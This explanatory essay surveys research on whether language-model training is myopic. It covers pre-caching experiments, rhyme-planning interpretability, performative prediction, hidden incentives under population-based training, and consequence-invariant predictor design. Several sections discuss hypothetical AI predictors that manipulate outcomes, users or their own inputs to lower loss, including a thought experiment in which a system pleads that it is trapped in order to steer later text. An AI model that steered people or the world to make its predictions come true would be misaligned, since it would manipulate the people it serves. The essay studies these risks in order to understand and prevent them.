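But both losses adjust f, so training pushes it to put into y whatever helps with either prediction. If y has limited room, f will give up some accuracy on z1 whenever that allows a larger gain on z2; with unlimited room, it would not need to compromise. A transformer's hidden states are like y, and its output probabilities are like the predictions of g1 and g2. Training can make the hidden states carry information for later predictions, but it does not reward outputs for making later text easier to predict. That would change if g2 received g1's own answer during training and the gradient could pass through it, because f would then be under pressure to influence that answer.

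### Blocking the gradients

Earlier computation might also help later without pre-caching, because what the model computed to predict one word may be useful again. For example, a model that recognises a paragraph as legal prose can use that fact at every word. Wu and colleagues call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

To measure how much each explanation contributes, they trained some transformers without the off-diagonal terms. In this myopic training, later tokens can still use earlier hidden states, but their losses cannot change the computation that produced those states. Any help the model gets from earlier states must then come from breadcrumbs. The myopia gap is the loss after myopic training minus the loss after ordinary training.

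They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching ought to matter. At each of 64 steps, the network receives a random number x_n and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the right answer is x_n. If it is on, the right answer is

sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})

A small network with two layers struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at every step and add up the stored results when it needs them. At p = 0.01, each stored sine has about a 90 per cent chance of never being needed. The ordinary network learned to store them anyway and reached a loss of 0.096. The myopic network's loss was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 it would have got by always answering zero. (These figures measure numerical error, scaled by p, and are not in nats.)

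Wu and colleagues got a very different result with ordinary text. They trained networks with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each.

| Model | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic training, using earlier states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier states | 5.33 |

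Access to earlier states lowered the loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model kept 94 per cent of that benefit. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but then fell behind. The model with a loss of 3.26 could use the information the ordinary model had stored for later tokens without having to store any itself, yet its loss was only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. In a network of this size, pre-caching seems to improve later predictions slightly while making the prediction of the next token very slightly worse.

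Wu and colleagues applied both kinds of training to Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. These models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so some of the gap may come from disrupting what they had already learned. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments with networks of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, where myopic training also reduced performance very little at the smallest size and more as size increased, but it gives no figures. Passages of 64 tokens are also too short for a model to store information for use hundreds of tokens later, so these experiments could underestimate pre-caching in long documents.

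### What the notes are for

Factors other than model size also affect the gap between ordinary and myopic training. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny networks on simple children's stories and found a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues did, with a loss of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. Part of the difference may come from their stricter method. Wu and colleagues let later losses adjust the weights that convert an earlier state into a signal for attention, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked that too.

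Much pre-caching is closer to record-keeping than to planning what to write. For instance, copying a phrase from earlier in a text typically takes two steps of attention. The first records, for each token, which token came before it. When a word comes up again, the second uses these records to find the token that followed it earlier, and predicts that token. Rofin and colleagues built a task that needs this kind of mechanism, and myopic networks could not learn it. In their story models, by contrast, simple grammar hardly depended on pre-caching.

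They also describe circuit sharing, another way a computation can appear where it has no immediate use. Because every position shares the same weights, a computation that training strengthened at one position will also run at others. They found that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represented squares with no bearing on the next move, though less accurately than squares that mattered. They attribute this to a mixture of pre-caching and circuit sharing. Finding a feature with no apparent immediate use therefore doesn't prove that training put it there to help with later tokens.

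Researchers can often predict upcoming tokens from a model's hidden states. Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching or breadcrumbs better explains this in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They erased features one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features that mainly affected later predictions were less useful for forecasting tokens up to five places ahead than features that mainly affected the next prediction. This favours breadcrumbs, at least in this model. The researchers had only the finished model, so they could not trace which gradients had produced the features during training.

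### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets allow a more direct test, because the second line has to end on a particular sound and the earlier words should lead up to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports such a test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

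Later studies generally count something as planning only if an internal state both causes the later word (forward planning) and shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning). Being able to read the later word off the hidden states is not enough. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose future outputs would be easy to read in advance although the task requires no planning.

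In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average hidden state for first lines ending in one rhyme and subtracted the average for another rhyme. They then scaled up the difference and added it to the model's hidden state at a single token. Doing this at the last word of the first line changed the second line's rhyme in every model. For example, one second line ended "enduring sun and rain" instead of "enduring every trick". They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had been leading towards it.

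Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models, including small ones, but this may be too strong. The rhyme sound comes from the last word of the first line, so altering the model's state at that word is close to altering the prompt. A model could retrieve the sound from there only when it nears the end of the second line. Such late retrieval is a harder way to explain a plan held at the line break, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

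*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reached a similar result with a different method. It tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a run with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly followed the replacement, switching to the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time at the most effective layer. The others kept relying on the last word of the first line, even though the state at the line break contained information about the rhyme.

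In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced about 90 per cent of the effect to five attention heads, the units that compute attention within a layer. Around layer 30 of 62, these heads copy the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63 per cent figure is uncertain (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). The contrast with the other models is still clear. Size alone cannot explain it, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and showed almost no effect.

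Evidence for backward planning in smaller models is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the altered second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. Maar and colleagues found some preparation in every model. Both results could hold if the preparation is slight, since Maar and colleagues' test only required the models to beat chance. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" had no effect until the final word, so the model seems to have improvised. On programming problems, the same model planned in 13 cases and improvised in 11, and the results were unclear for the other 36.

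Several of these models had gone through post-training, so their behaviour alone does not show what next-token prediction can produce. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a production model, and Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments used instruction-tuned models. Ma and Rui do not say which versions they tested. The best evidence about base models comes from Maar and colleagues, who tested base and instruction-tuned versions of nearly every model. The effect at the line break appeared in the base versions of both Gemma models, so pretraining can produce it. The tuned versions generally scored higher on measures of planning.

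Nainani and colleagues also found plans in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, although some were for the wrong token. The base version solved 7 of the 13 programming problems on which the instruction-tuned version had planned, and all 11 on which the tuned version had improvised. The researchers had selected only problems that the tuned version could solve. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists in the base model.

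Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on Bachmann and Nagarajan's criticism of teacher forcing, suggest why pretraining might encourage planning only weakly. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake does not affect the rest of the sentence. Planning would help more if the model had to continue from its own "a".

### Predicting several tokens at once

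In ordinary training, information about a distant token lowers the loss only if it helps with the next token or attention carries it forward. Multi-token prediction rewards it directly. The developer adds further output layers that predict the tokens two, three or more places ahead from the same hidden state. With K predictions at each position, and ignoring the end of the text, the loss becomes

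L_multi = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_{k=1…K} log p_k(x_{t+k} | x_1 … x_t)

Setting K to 1 gives the ordinary loss. With K = 3, a model that has received "The children fed the" must predict "geese", "some" and "bread" before it receives any of them. A hidden state with no information about "bread" raises the loss at that position, even if the model could have worked out that word later.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared next-token and multi-token training in small networks. One task was to find a path between two points in a graph, whose connections the prompt listed in random order. On paths of six points, including the start and the goal, the multi-token model was right 85 per cent of the time and the next-token model 60 per cent. On paths of four points, the multi-token model scored 88 per cent and the next-token model 92 per cent, a difference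 well within the variation between runs. On an artificial grammar, both models' internal states were mostly informative about the next few tokens. Across all their tests, they found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

The ordinary model also looked ahead when the task required it. On the shorter paths, before the model began to answer, its internal states held more information about the second intermediate point than the first, as though it were working backwards from the goal. Each puzzle had two correct paths. The same states held 7.6 times as much information about the correct path the model did not choose as about a decoy, but on the longer paths this ratio was only 1.45. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that how far a model looks ahead depends mainly on the task.

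*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a tension in the hidden state between predicting the current token and storing information for later ones. Multi-token prediction adds losses that strengthen the signal in favour of later tokens, but the two roles still compete for room in the hidden state. The paper proposes separating them instead.

Under either approach, the targets still come from existing text, so training doesn't reward the model for favouring a word that would have made the rest easier to predict.

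## Does training reward making the world easier to predict?

A predictor's loss can fall because its predictions improve or because the text becomes easier to predict. If everyone wrote in stock phrases, every language model would have a lower loss. Teacher forcing prevents a model from making the rest of a document easier to predict during training. But people read what models write, act on it and publish some of it, so a model's outputs can affect the text that developers collect to train later models. Whether training rewards such effects depends on how the developer uses the changed text.

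### Two terms in the gradient

Let z be a piece of text, and ℓ(z; θ) the loss on it of a model with weights θ. Let p_θ(z) be the probability of drawing z from the data. This p describes the data, not the model's predictions, and the subscript allows for data that depend on the model. The expected loss is

L(θ) = Σ p_θ(z) ℓ(z; θ)

A change in the weights could alter both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

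∇L = Σ p_θ(z) ∇ℓ(z; θ) + Σ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p_θ(z)

Since ∇p_θ(z) equals p_θ(z) ∇log p_θ(z), both are averages over the data:

∇L = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)]

*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) calls the first term the standard risk gradient and the second the indirect effect through the distribution shift. The first rewards better predictions of the existing text, while the second rewards changing the text. The signals through attention that produce pre-caching are part of the first term.

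Suppose that half the text consists of weather reports, with a loss of 1 nat per token, and half of poems, with a loss of 3 nats. Suppose also that increasing one weight would somehow lead people to write more weather reports and fewer poems, so that the weather reports' share rises by 0.1 per unit of weight and the poems' share falls by the same amount. The second term for that weight is 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.2. Gradient descent on the full expression would increase the weight even if the model became no better at predicting either kind of text. If the corpus is fixed, changing the weight doesn't change the shares, so the second term is zero.

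Ordinary training leaves out the second term even when the data do respond to the model, because the program treats each batch of text as fixed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that computing the full gradient requires knowing how the data respond to the model, which here means knowing how each weight affects what people write. A developer who wanted to include the second term would have to estimate it, and *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) proposes an algorithm for doing so.

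A model trained on a fixed corpus therefore has nothing to gain from changing the data. It may gain something if the data respond to its predictions, but gradient descent on each batch does not reward changing them. This is a weaker safeguard, because another part of the training procedure might reward it.

### A rule against selecting for consequences

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design rule that training should never favour a predictor for the effects of its deployed outputs. They call training that follows this rule consequence-invariant. The rule covers the objective, the updates and the choice between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. It applies whether the developer has observed the effects or only predicts or hopes for them.

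They also give a formal version. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Let Q_t be the predictor after t updates, and let σQ_t be the predictor that answers each question as Q_t would answer the relabelled one. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

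ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

where ν is the probability that an update turns one predictor into the other. Suppose a training program gave a bonus to predictors whose published forecasts caused more coins to land heads. Swapping the labels would turn a predictor that causes heads into one that causes tails, and the program would no longer favour it. The two sides would then differ, so the rule forbids the bonus.

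The rule still allows a predictor to learn about consequences. A developer may train it to say how a market would react to a published forecast, but may not keep one predictor over another because of how the market did react. A record of that reaction may be used in a new training run, but not in the current one. Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal rule needs more work. Symmetry also prevents steering towards some outcomes better than others. In one of their examples, forecasts influence whether a number moves up or down. A predictor with the required symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

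A single run of next-token prediction on a fixed corpus obeys the informal rule, provided that the developer also chooses the checkpoint by its loss on existing text. But the Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose also differs from a language model in its output and its data. It gives the probability that a statement is true, rather than probabilities for the next token. If a web page says that the Earth is flat, this is recorded only as a claim that a named source made at a certain time. Whether the Earth is flat is a separate, unobserved variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are recorded as facts.

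A language model learns to repeat a popular myth as often as people do, whereas the Predictor should be able to give a high probability to "people repeat this" and a low one to the myth itself. Bengio and colleagues hope this will prevent the system from imitating the aims and deceptions of the people who wrote its data. For the same reason, they would not start from an existing language model. The Predictor is still a specification, and there is no finished algorithm for converting ordinary text into records that make this distinction. Their mathematical bound on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor requires assumptions beyond consequence-invariance.

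### Retraining when the data respond

A corpus is fixed only during a training run. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a lender that uses a predictive model to decide on loans. The lender's later records cover only the people whose loans it approved, so the model has influenced the data for its successor. The usual response to such changes is to retrain on the newer data.

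Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out where repeated retraining leads. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. Each round fits the best model to the data that the previous one produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over z drawn from D(θ_t)

If the process settles down, it reaches a stable point, where no other model would have lower loss on the data this model induces. This differs from the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would itself induce.

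They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A clue, X, is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. The loss is the squared error. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Somebody who fits a model to the coin before any prediction has influenced it gets θ = 0.2. Using that model changes the best fit to 0.24, and the next rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching the stable point at

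μ / (1 − ε) = 0.25

At this point, when X is +1, the model gives heads a probability of 75 per cent and the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The average squared error is 0.1875. The performative optimum is

μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.333

This model predicts 83 per cent when the true figure is 77 per cent, but the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the average error to 0.1833. At the stable point, the first term of the gradient is zero and the second is −0.1. Retraining stops there because it uses only the first term.

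Retraining can still change the data a great deal, and the new data may be easier to predict. But retraining doesn't select for that, because it never compares the data that different models would produce. It may also never converge. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0.

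"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss has a suitable shape and the data respond weakly enough to the model. The loss must be smooth, with constant β, and strongly convex, with constant γ, which means that it curves upwards at least as much as a quadratic bowl of curvature γ. The sensitivity of the data to the model, ε, must be below γ/β. With one more condition on the loss, the stable point is also close to the optimum. Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses, so the theorem gives no guarantee for language models. The distinction between the stable point and the optimum still applies to them, because it depends only on whether training compares models on the same data or compares each model on the data it would produce.

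*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why an optimal model is usually harder to find than a stable one. A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it induces and seeing whether anything changes. Confirming that a model is optimal requires comparing it with every other possible model, each on the data that it would induce. A developer who tries several models and keeps the one with the best results is making a small version of that comparison.

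### Hidden and revealed incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what happens when a training procedure makes such comparisons. They say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would adopt the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise the incentive is hidden, and the learner acts as if it did not exist. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

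A news recommender that is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive away less predictable readers, because losing them would raise its score. It will not learn to do this if it never gets feedback about its effect on who visits the site. But a program that compares several such recommenders over time may still detect the incentive.

When a learner in a real system doesn't follow an incentive, it is hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden or the learner was too weak to follow it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests simple enough that any learner should follow an incentive once it is revealed.

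In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both have an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step. If both variances are 1, a learner that always predicts 0.51 for the first number and 0 for the second has a total expected error of about 1.26 per step, compared with 2 for a learner that always predicts zero for both. The learner passes the test if it predicts zero anyway.

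Ordinary stochastic gradient descent passed the test. Each update moves the prediction towards the number that has just appeared, and those numbers average zero. If a prediction lowers the error at the next step, that happens too late to affect the update for that prediction.

Population-based training often failed. This method uses ordinary gradient descent to train many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth, including their weights, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose prediction has drifted above 0.5 tends to have a lower error afterwards, so the method copies it. The method failed more often when copying was frequent and when the population was large, because a larger population is more likely to contain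 such a learner.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. Always cooperating therefore averages 0, and always defecting averages −½. Each learner's objective is to maximise only its current reward, so it passes the test if it defects. A simple reinforcement learning method passed, but population-based training often produced learners that cooperated.

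The researchers identified two ways in which the outer procedure could introduce an incentive to cooperate. First, it judges learners over several steps, which captures delayed benefits. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over an interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, which this explanation does not cover. The second explanation is that a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it is likely to be collecting the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

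Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, can make the second mistake without any outer loop. The learner mostly repeats its previous move, so most of its experience is of defecting after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0. Cooperation then seems about as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs the learner settled on cooperating most of the time, and it kept doing so in runs of 50,000 steps. This happened only when the learner started with one invented memory of mutual defection and with its previous move set to "cooperate". Without that start, it always learned to defect.

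As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to another learner, so the outer procedure is less likely to copy it. This reduced failures in both tests almost to the level of ordinary training. However, when there were only ten learners and the outer procedure copied at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

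Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation, in which a small network recommended news to ten types of reader. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. These built-in effects changed readers' interests and the mix of readers even under ordinary training. Population-based training improved accuracy sooner, but it also changed the mix of readers faster and their interests faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more change among learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy and less among weaker ones. Moving learners between copies of the simulation did not noticeably reduce the change, perhaps because the copies had become different enough to need different recommendations.

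The baseline result shows that readers changed under both kinds of training, so a change in the data after a model's release does not by itself show that training rewarded the change. The unit tests give clearer evidence on this point, because the same loss or reward produced opposite behaviour depending on how the surrounding procedure selected learners.

### Choosing a model by its results in use

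Developers save many checkpoints and release few of them. If they choose by loss on existing text, the effects of release don't influence the choice. But if they release several versions and keep the one that does best with users, they add an outer loop of the kind that Krueger and colleagues studied. Bengio and colleagues' rule forbids this, even if developers measure success only by prediction error after release.

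By itself, this selection is weak. Choosing one of eight versions provides at most three bits of information (log₂ 8), while gradient descent adjusts every weight on every batch. Krueger and colleagues found failures mainly with large populations and frequent copying, and a developer who compares a handful of versions a few times a year has neither. Three bits can still matter if the versions already differ in some important way, because the developer then only has to choose a version with a tendency that training produced for another reason.

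A developer's choice between versions can favour different effects depending on who benefits from them. Suppose a developer gives version A to half its users and version B to the other half for a month. If A makes its own users more predictable or more dependent, A's figures will reflect that. But if A makes the whole web more predictable, B benefits equally, much as in context swapping, and the comparison does not favour A. Such a test could therefore select for influence over a model's own users much more easily than for influence over the world's text. Developers also tend to measure ratings or continued use rather than prediction loss, and a version that raises those figures need not make anything easier to predict. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues used tiny learners, so they show that this kind of selection is possible but not how strong it is for language models.

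The loop becomes stronger when developers keep training the same model on reactions to its outputs. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) note that companies often update released models with fresh data on users' preferences. They simulated this with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one. They gave a small model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In every later cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest version and the rejected ones from the original model.

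The trait reliably grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous weights, in some runs until it reached an extreme, but it mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the original weights. The researchers assumed that users always prefer the newer answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether real users would push a model this way. It does suggest that the effect of a steady preference can build up over many updates if the weights carry over. This loop rewards answers that people prefer, so it would favour predictability only if people preferred predictable answers.

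### Training on text that earlier models wrote

Later models also learn from web pages that earlier models helped to write. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that this partly undermines the case that training is blind to consequences, because the data are no longer independent of what models do, but it leaves open what follows. Within any single run, the text already exists and the second term of the gradient is still zero, so any selection for making the world easier to predict has to happen between runs.

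Copying alone does not select for any trait, because a successor that predicts its training text accurately will show each trait as often as that text does. In biological terms, traits are inherited but don't affect reproductive success, so they should persist or drift.

Roe and colleagues found something close to this. They trained four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on documents with a particular trait, had them write new documents, trained fresh copies of the models on those, and repeated the cycle. They counted a trait as amplified if its score, out of 100, was at least 15 points above the first trained model's in the fourth cycle or later. This happened in only 12 of 270 trials. In the examples they highlight, the trait grew when each cycle used 30 documents, but held steady or faded with 50. When they trained on chat answers instead, adding two examples at the start turned growth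 into decay. Traits that did grow usually made the text less coherent, and one model came to answer almost entirely in emojis. These experiments were many orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining, but they give little reason to expect unfiltered copying to strengthen a trait steadily.

People do not publish everything a model writes, however. Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and users publish 80 per cent of its outputs in style A and 20 per cent of those in style B. The published text is then 80 per cent style A, and a successor that predicts it accurately will write in style A 80 per cent of the time. After another round of the same filtering, the figure is 94 per cent. Repeated rounds select strongly for what users choose to publish, even though each training run only matches the model to its training text.

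Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that training only on outputs that pass a filter is a special case of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. They then tested this kind of training on Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using three kinds of planning puzzle. The model attempted 1,000 puzzles of each kind, a program discarded the wrong answers, and the researchers trained the next generation on the correct ones by ordinary next-token prediction. If several generations had solved the same puzzle, they kept the shortest plan. After five generations, the number of solved puzzles rose by 196 per cent for two kinds of puzzle and by 401 per cent for the third. For one kind, where the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, the fifth generation found many of up to 35.

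Corrêa and colleagues argue that something similar already happens through the web, because GPT-3.5's training data included text that people had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share. These choices imply a reward that nobody wrote down, and it could conflict with a developer's safety training. Any bias in what people share might also build up over generations of models.

This loop probably runs more slowly on the open web than in the experiment. The experiment's filter was a program that made no mistakes, the researchers measured progress on the same puzzles that supplied the training data, and every example came from a model. Human text slows the loop. In the example of the two styles, if 90 per cent of each new corpus is human writing split evenly between them, style A rises from 50 to about 53 per cent and stays there. This calculation assumes people don't start to imitate the models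 they read, and no experiment here measures how much they do.

Bengio and colleagues' rule for a single run would not prevent this kind of selection, because it lets the results of deployment enter the data for the next run. They rely on a separate assumption that data collection is neutral, which filtering by users can violate even if nobody intends to steer the model. This filtering favors text that users keep and copy. It would favor predictable text if, for instance, a developer discarded any text on which an earlier model had a high loss.

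## What if a prediction changes its own outcome?

Suppose a newspaper asks a language model how likely a bank is to suffer a run this week, and prints the answer. A high figure frightens depositors into withdrawing their money, while a low one reassures them. Researchers call a prediction performative if publishing it changes the outcome it predicts. Nobody can tell whether such a prediction is accurate until people have reacted to it.

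Let p be the probability that the newspaper prints, and f(p) the actual probability of a run once people have read it. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means that it is still right after everyone has seen it. Some questions have several fixed points. Suppose that printing 0.5 would leave the bank with an even chance of a run, and that printing 0.95 would cause enough panic to make a run 95 per cent likely. The expected losses are

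0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.693 nats

0.95 × 0.0513 + 0.05 × 2.9957 = 0.199 nats

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The second has a lower loss only because a near-certain run is easier to predict than one with even odds. A system that chose the more accurate forecast would therefore announce the run, and the run would probably happen.

Other questions have no fixed point. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Askell describes a machine that predicts Bob's actions with 99 per cent accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions. When he sees one, he tries to falsify it by doing the action if the machine gives it less than a 50 per cent chance, and not doing it otherwise. No forecast is right once Bob has read it, because his behaviour switches abruptly at 50 per cent. If f is instead continuous, so that small changes in the forecast have only small effects, Brouwer's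 fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point.

### What fixed text leaves open

A large corpus contains many forecasts of bank runs and many accounts of what followed, so a model can learn that predicting a bank run can help cause one. But under teacher forcing, depositors never see the model's own forecasts, so no update rewards it for making a self-fulfilling one.

Several models could therefore have the same loss on the corpus but give the newspaper different answers. One might give the figure that a journalist would probably have written. Another might predict how readers will react and give the fixed point with the lowest loss, and a third might give the calmest fixed point. If the second and third do this only when live readers will see the answer, training on old text won't favor any of the three.

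*How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that the training goal calls for the first kind of answer, because a prediction should depend only on how likely the output is to appear in the training data. The paper accepts that such a model will be miscalibrated when its predictions affect the outcome. The argument is plausible, since choosing among fixed points takes extra computation that training never rewarded. But it is about how a model generalizes to a new situation, which the loss on old text does not determine.

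### The Predict-O-Matic and its critics

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a forecasting machine that is meant only to be accurate. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* picks out two of the machine's problems. Its answers move share prices and votes, so they can become self-fulfilling, and it also nudges the world towards being easier to predict. Even an honest forecaster can't avoid the first problem if its audience is large enough, but the second requires something that favours one self-fulfilling prediction over another because of its low loss.

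Byrnes (2019), in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, describes how that might happen to a system trained to fill in missing text. The danger arises in what he calls an interactive environment, where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose the developers ask for a promising solar cell material and then give the system journal articles about whatever it names. Articles on pyrite are confusing, while those on hematite are clear. If the system picks the most coherent story, it may answer "hematite" because the articles it then receives will be easier to predict.

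A reader called interstice replied that this is a fault in one way of producing answers. Suppose the system gives pyrite a 60 per cent chance and hematite 40 per cent, and divides each chance equally among the articles that could follow, 1,000 for pyrite and 10 for hematite. Each hematite continuation then has a probability of 4 per cent, and each pyrite continuation 0.06 per cent. A program that searches for the most probable continuation will answer "hematite". A program that samples will answer "pyrite" 60 per cent of the time, because the probabilities of all the pyrite continuations add up. Byrnes agreed that the mistake was illogical, but still thought a practical system might make it if it compared only a few possible stories.

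In his second example, a system completing a sentence about a new European law instead writes that it is trapped in a computer and needs to be given zeros. If this plea adds 60 nats of loss but then lowers the loss on each of the next 100 tokens by 2 nats, the total loss falls by 140 nats. interstice answered that gradient descent does not add up losses in this way. The plea is a bad prediction where it occurs, so the update makes it less likely, even if it would make later tokens easier to predict.

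Byrnes replied that a system might work out its influence on its inputs by abstract reasoning, without having discovered it by chance in training. That is possible, and it explains how a model could know about its influence, but not why training would lead the model to use that knowledge to make later text easier to predict.

If developers do train a system on the results of its own published forecasts, interstice expects it to settle at the first fixed point it meets, which need not be the one with the lowest loss. A bank-run example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, shows how this works. Their curve is

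f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the newspaper first prints 0.5, and each later forecast equals the frequency that the last one produced. The second forecast is 0.476, and the series falls towards 0.1. If the newspaper starts at 0.7, the second forecast is 0.718 and the series climbs towards 0.9. Where it ends depends on where it began, and at no stage does anyone compare the losses at 0.1 and 0.9.

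John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that a predictor would look for fixed points by default. He argued that today's learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data, and that a system cannot take its forecast as given while it is still working it out. Lukas Finnveden objected in the comments that if developers score the system on what happens after it makes its predictions, they will select for systems that find fixed points. They were imagining different kinds of training. Finnveden accepted that Maxwell's argument holds for training on a fixed set of data, and Maxwell thought Finnveden's setup sounded more like reinforcement learning.

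Another comment on that post shows that learning from results can favour a self-fulfilling outcome even if the learner assumes that its predictions have no effect. On each round the learner predicts A or B at random, in proportion to how often it thinks each occurs. Predicting A makes A happen 99 per cent of the time, and predicting B makes B happen every time. If the learner starts with an estimate of 50 per cent for each, B happens on 50.5 per cent of rounds, so its estimate for B rises and keeps rising towards 100 per cent. Freezing the model after training on old text prevents this drift.

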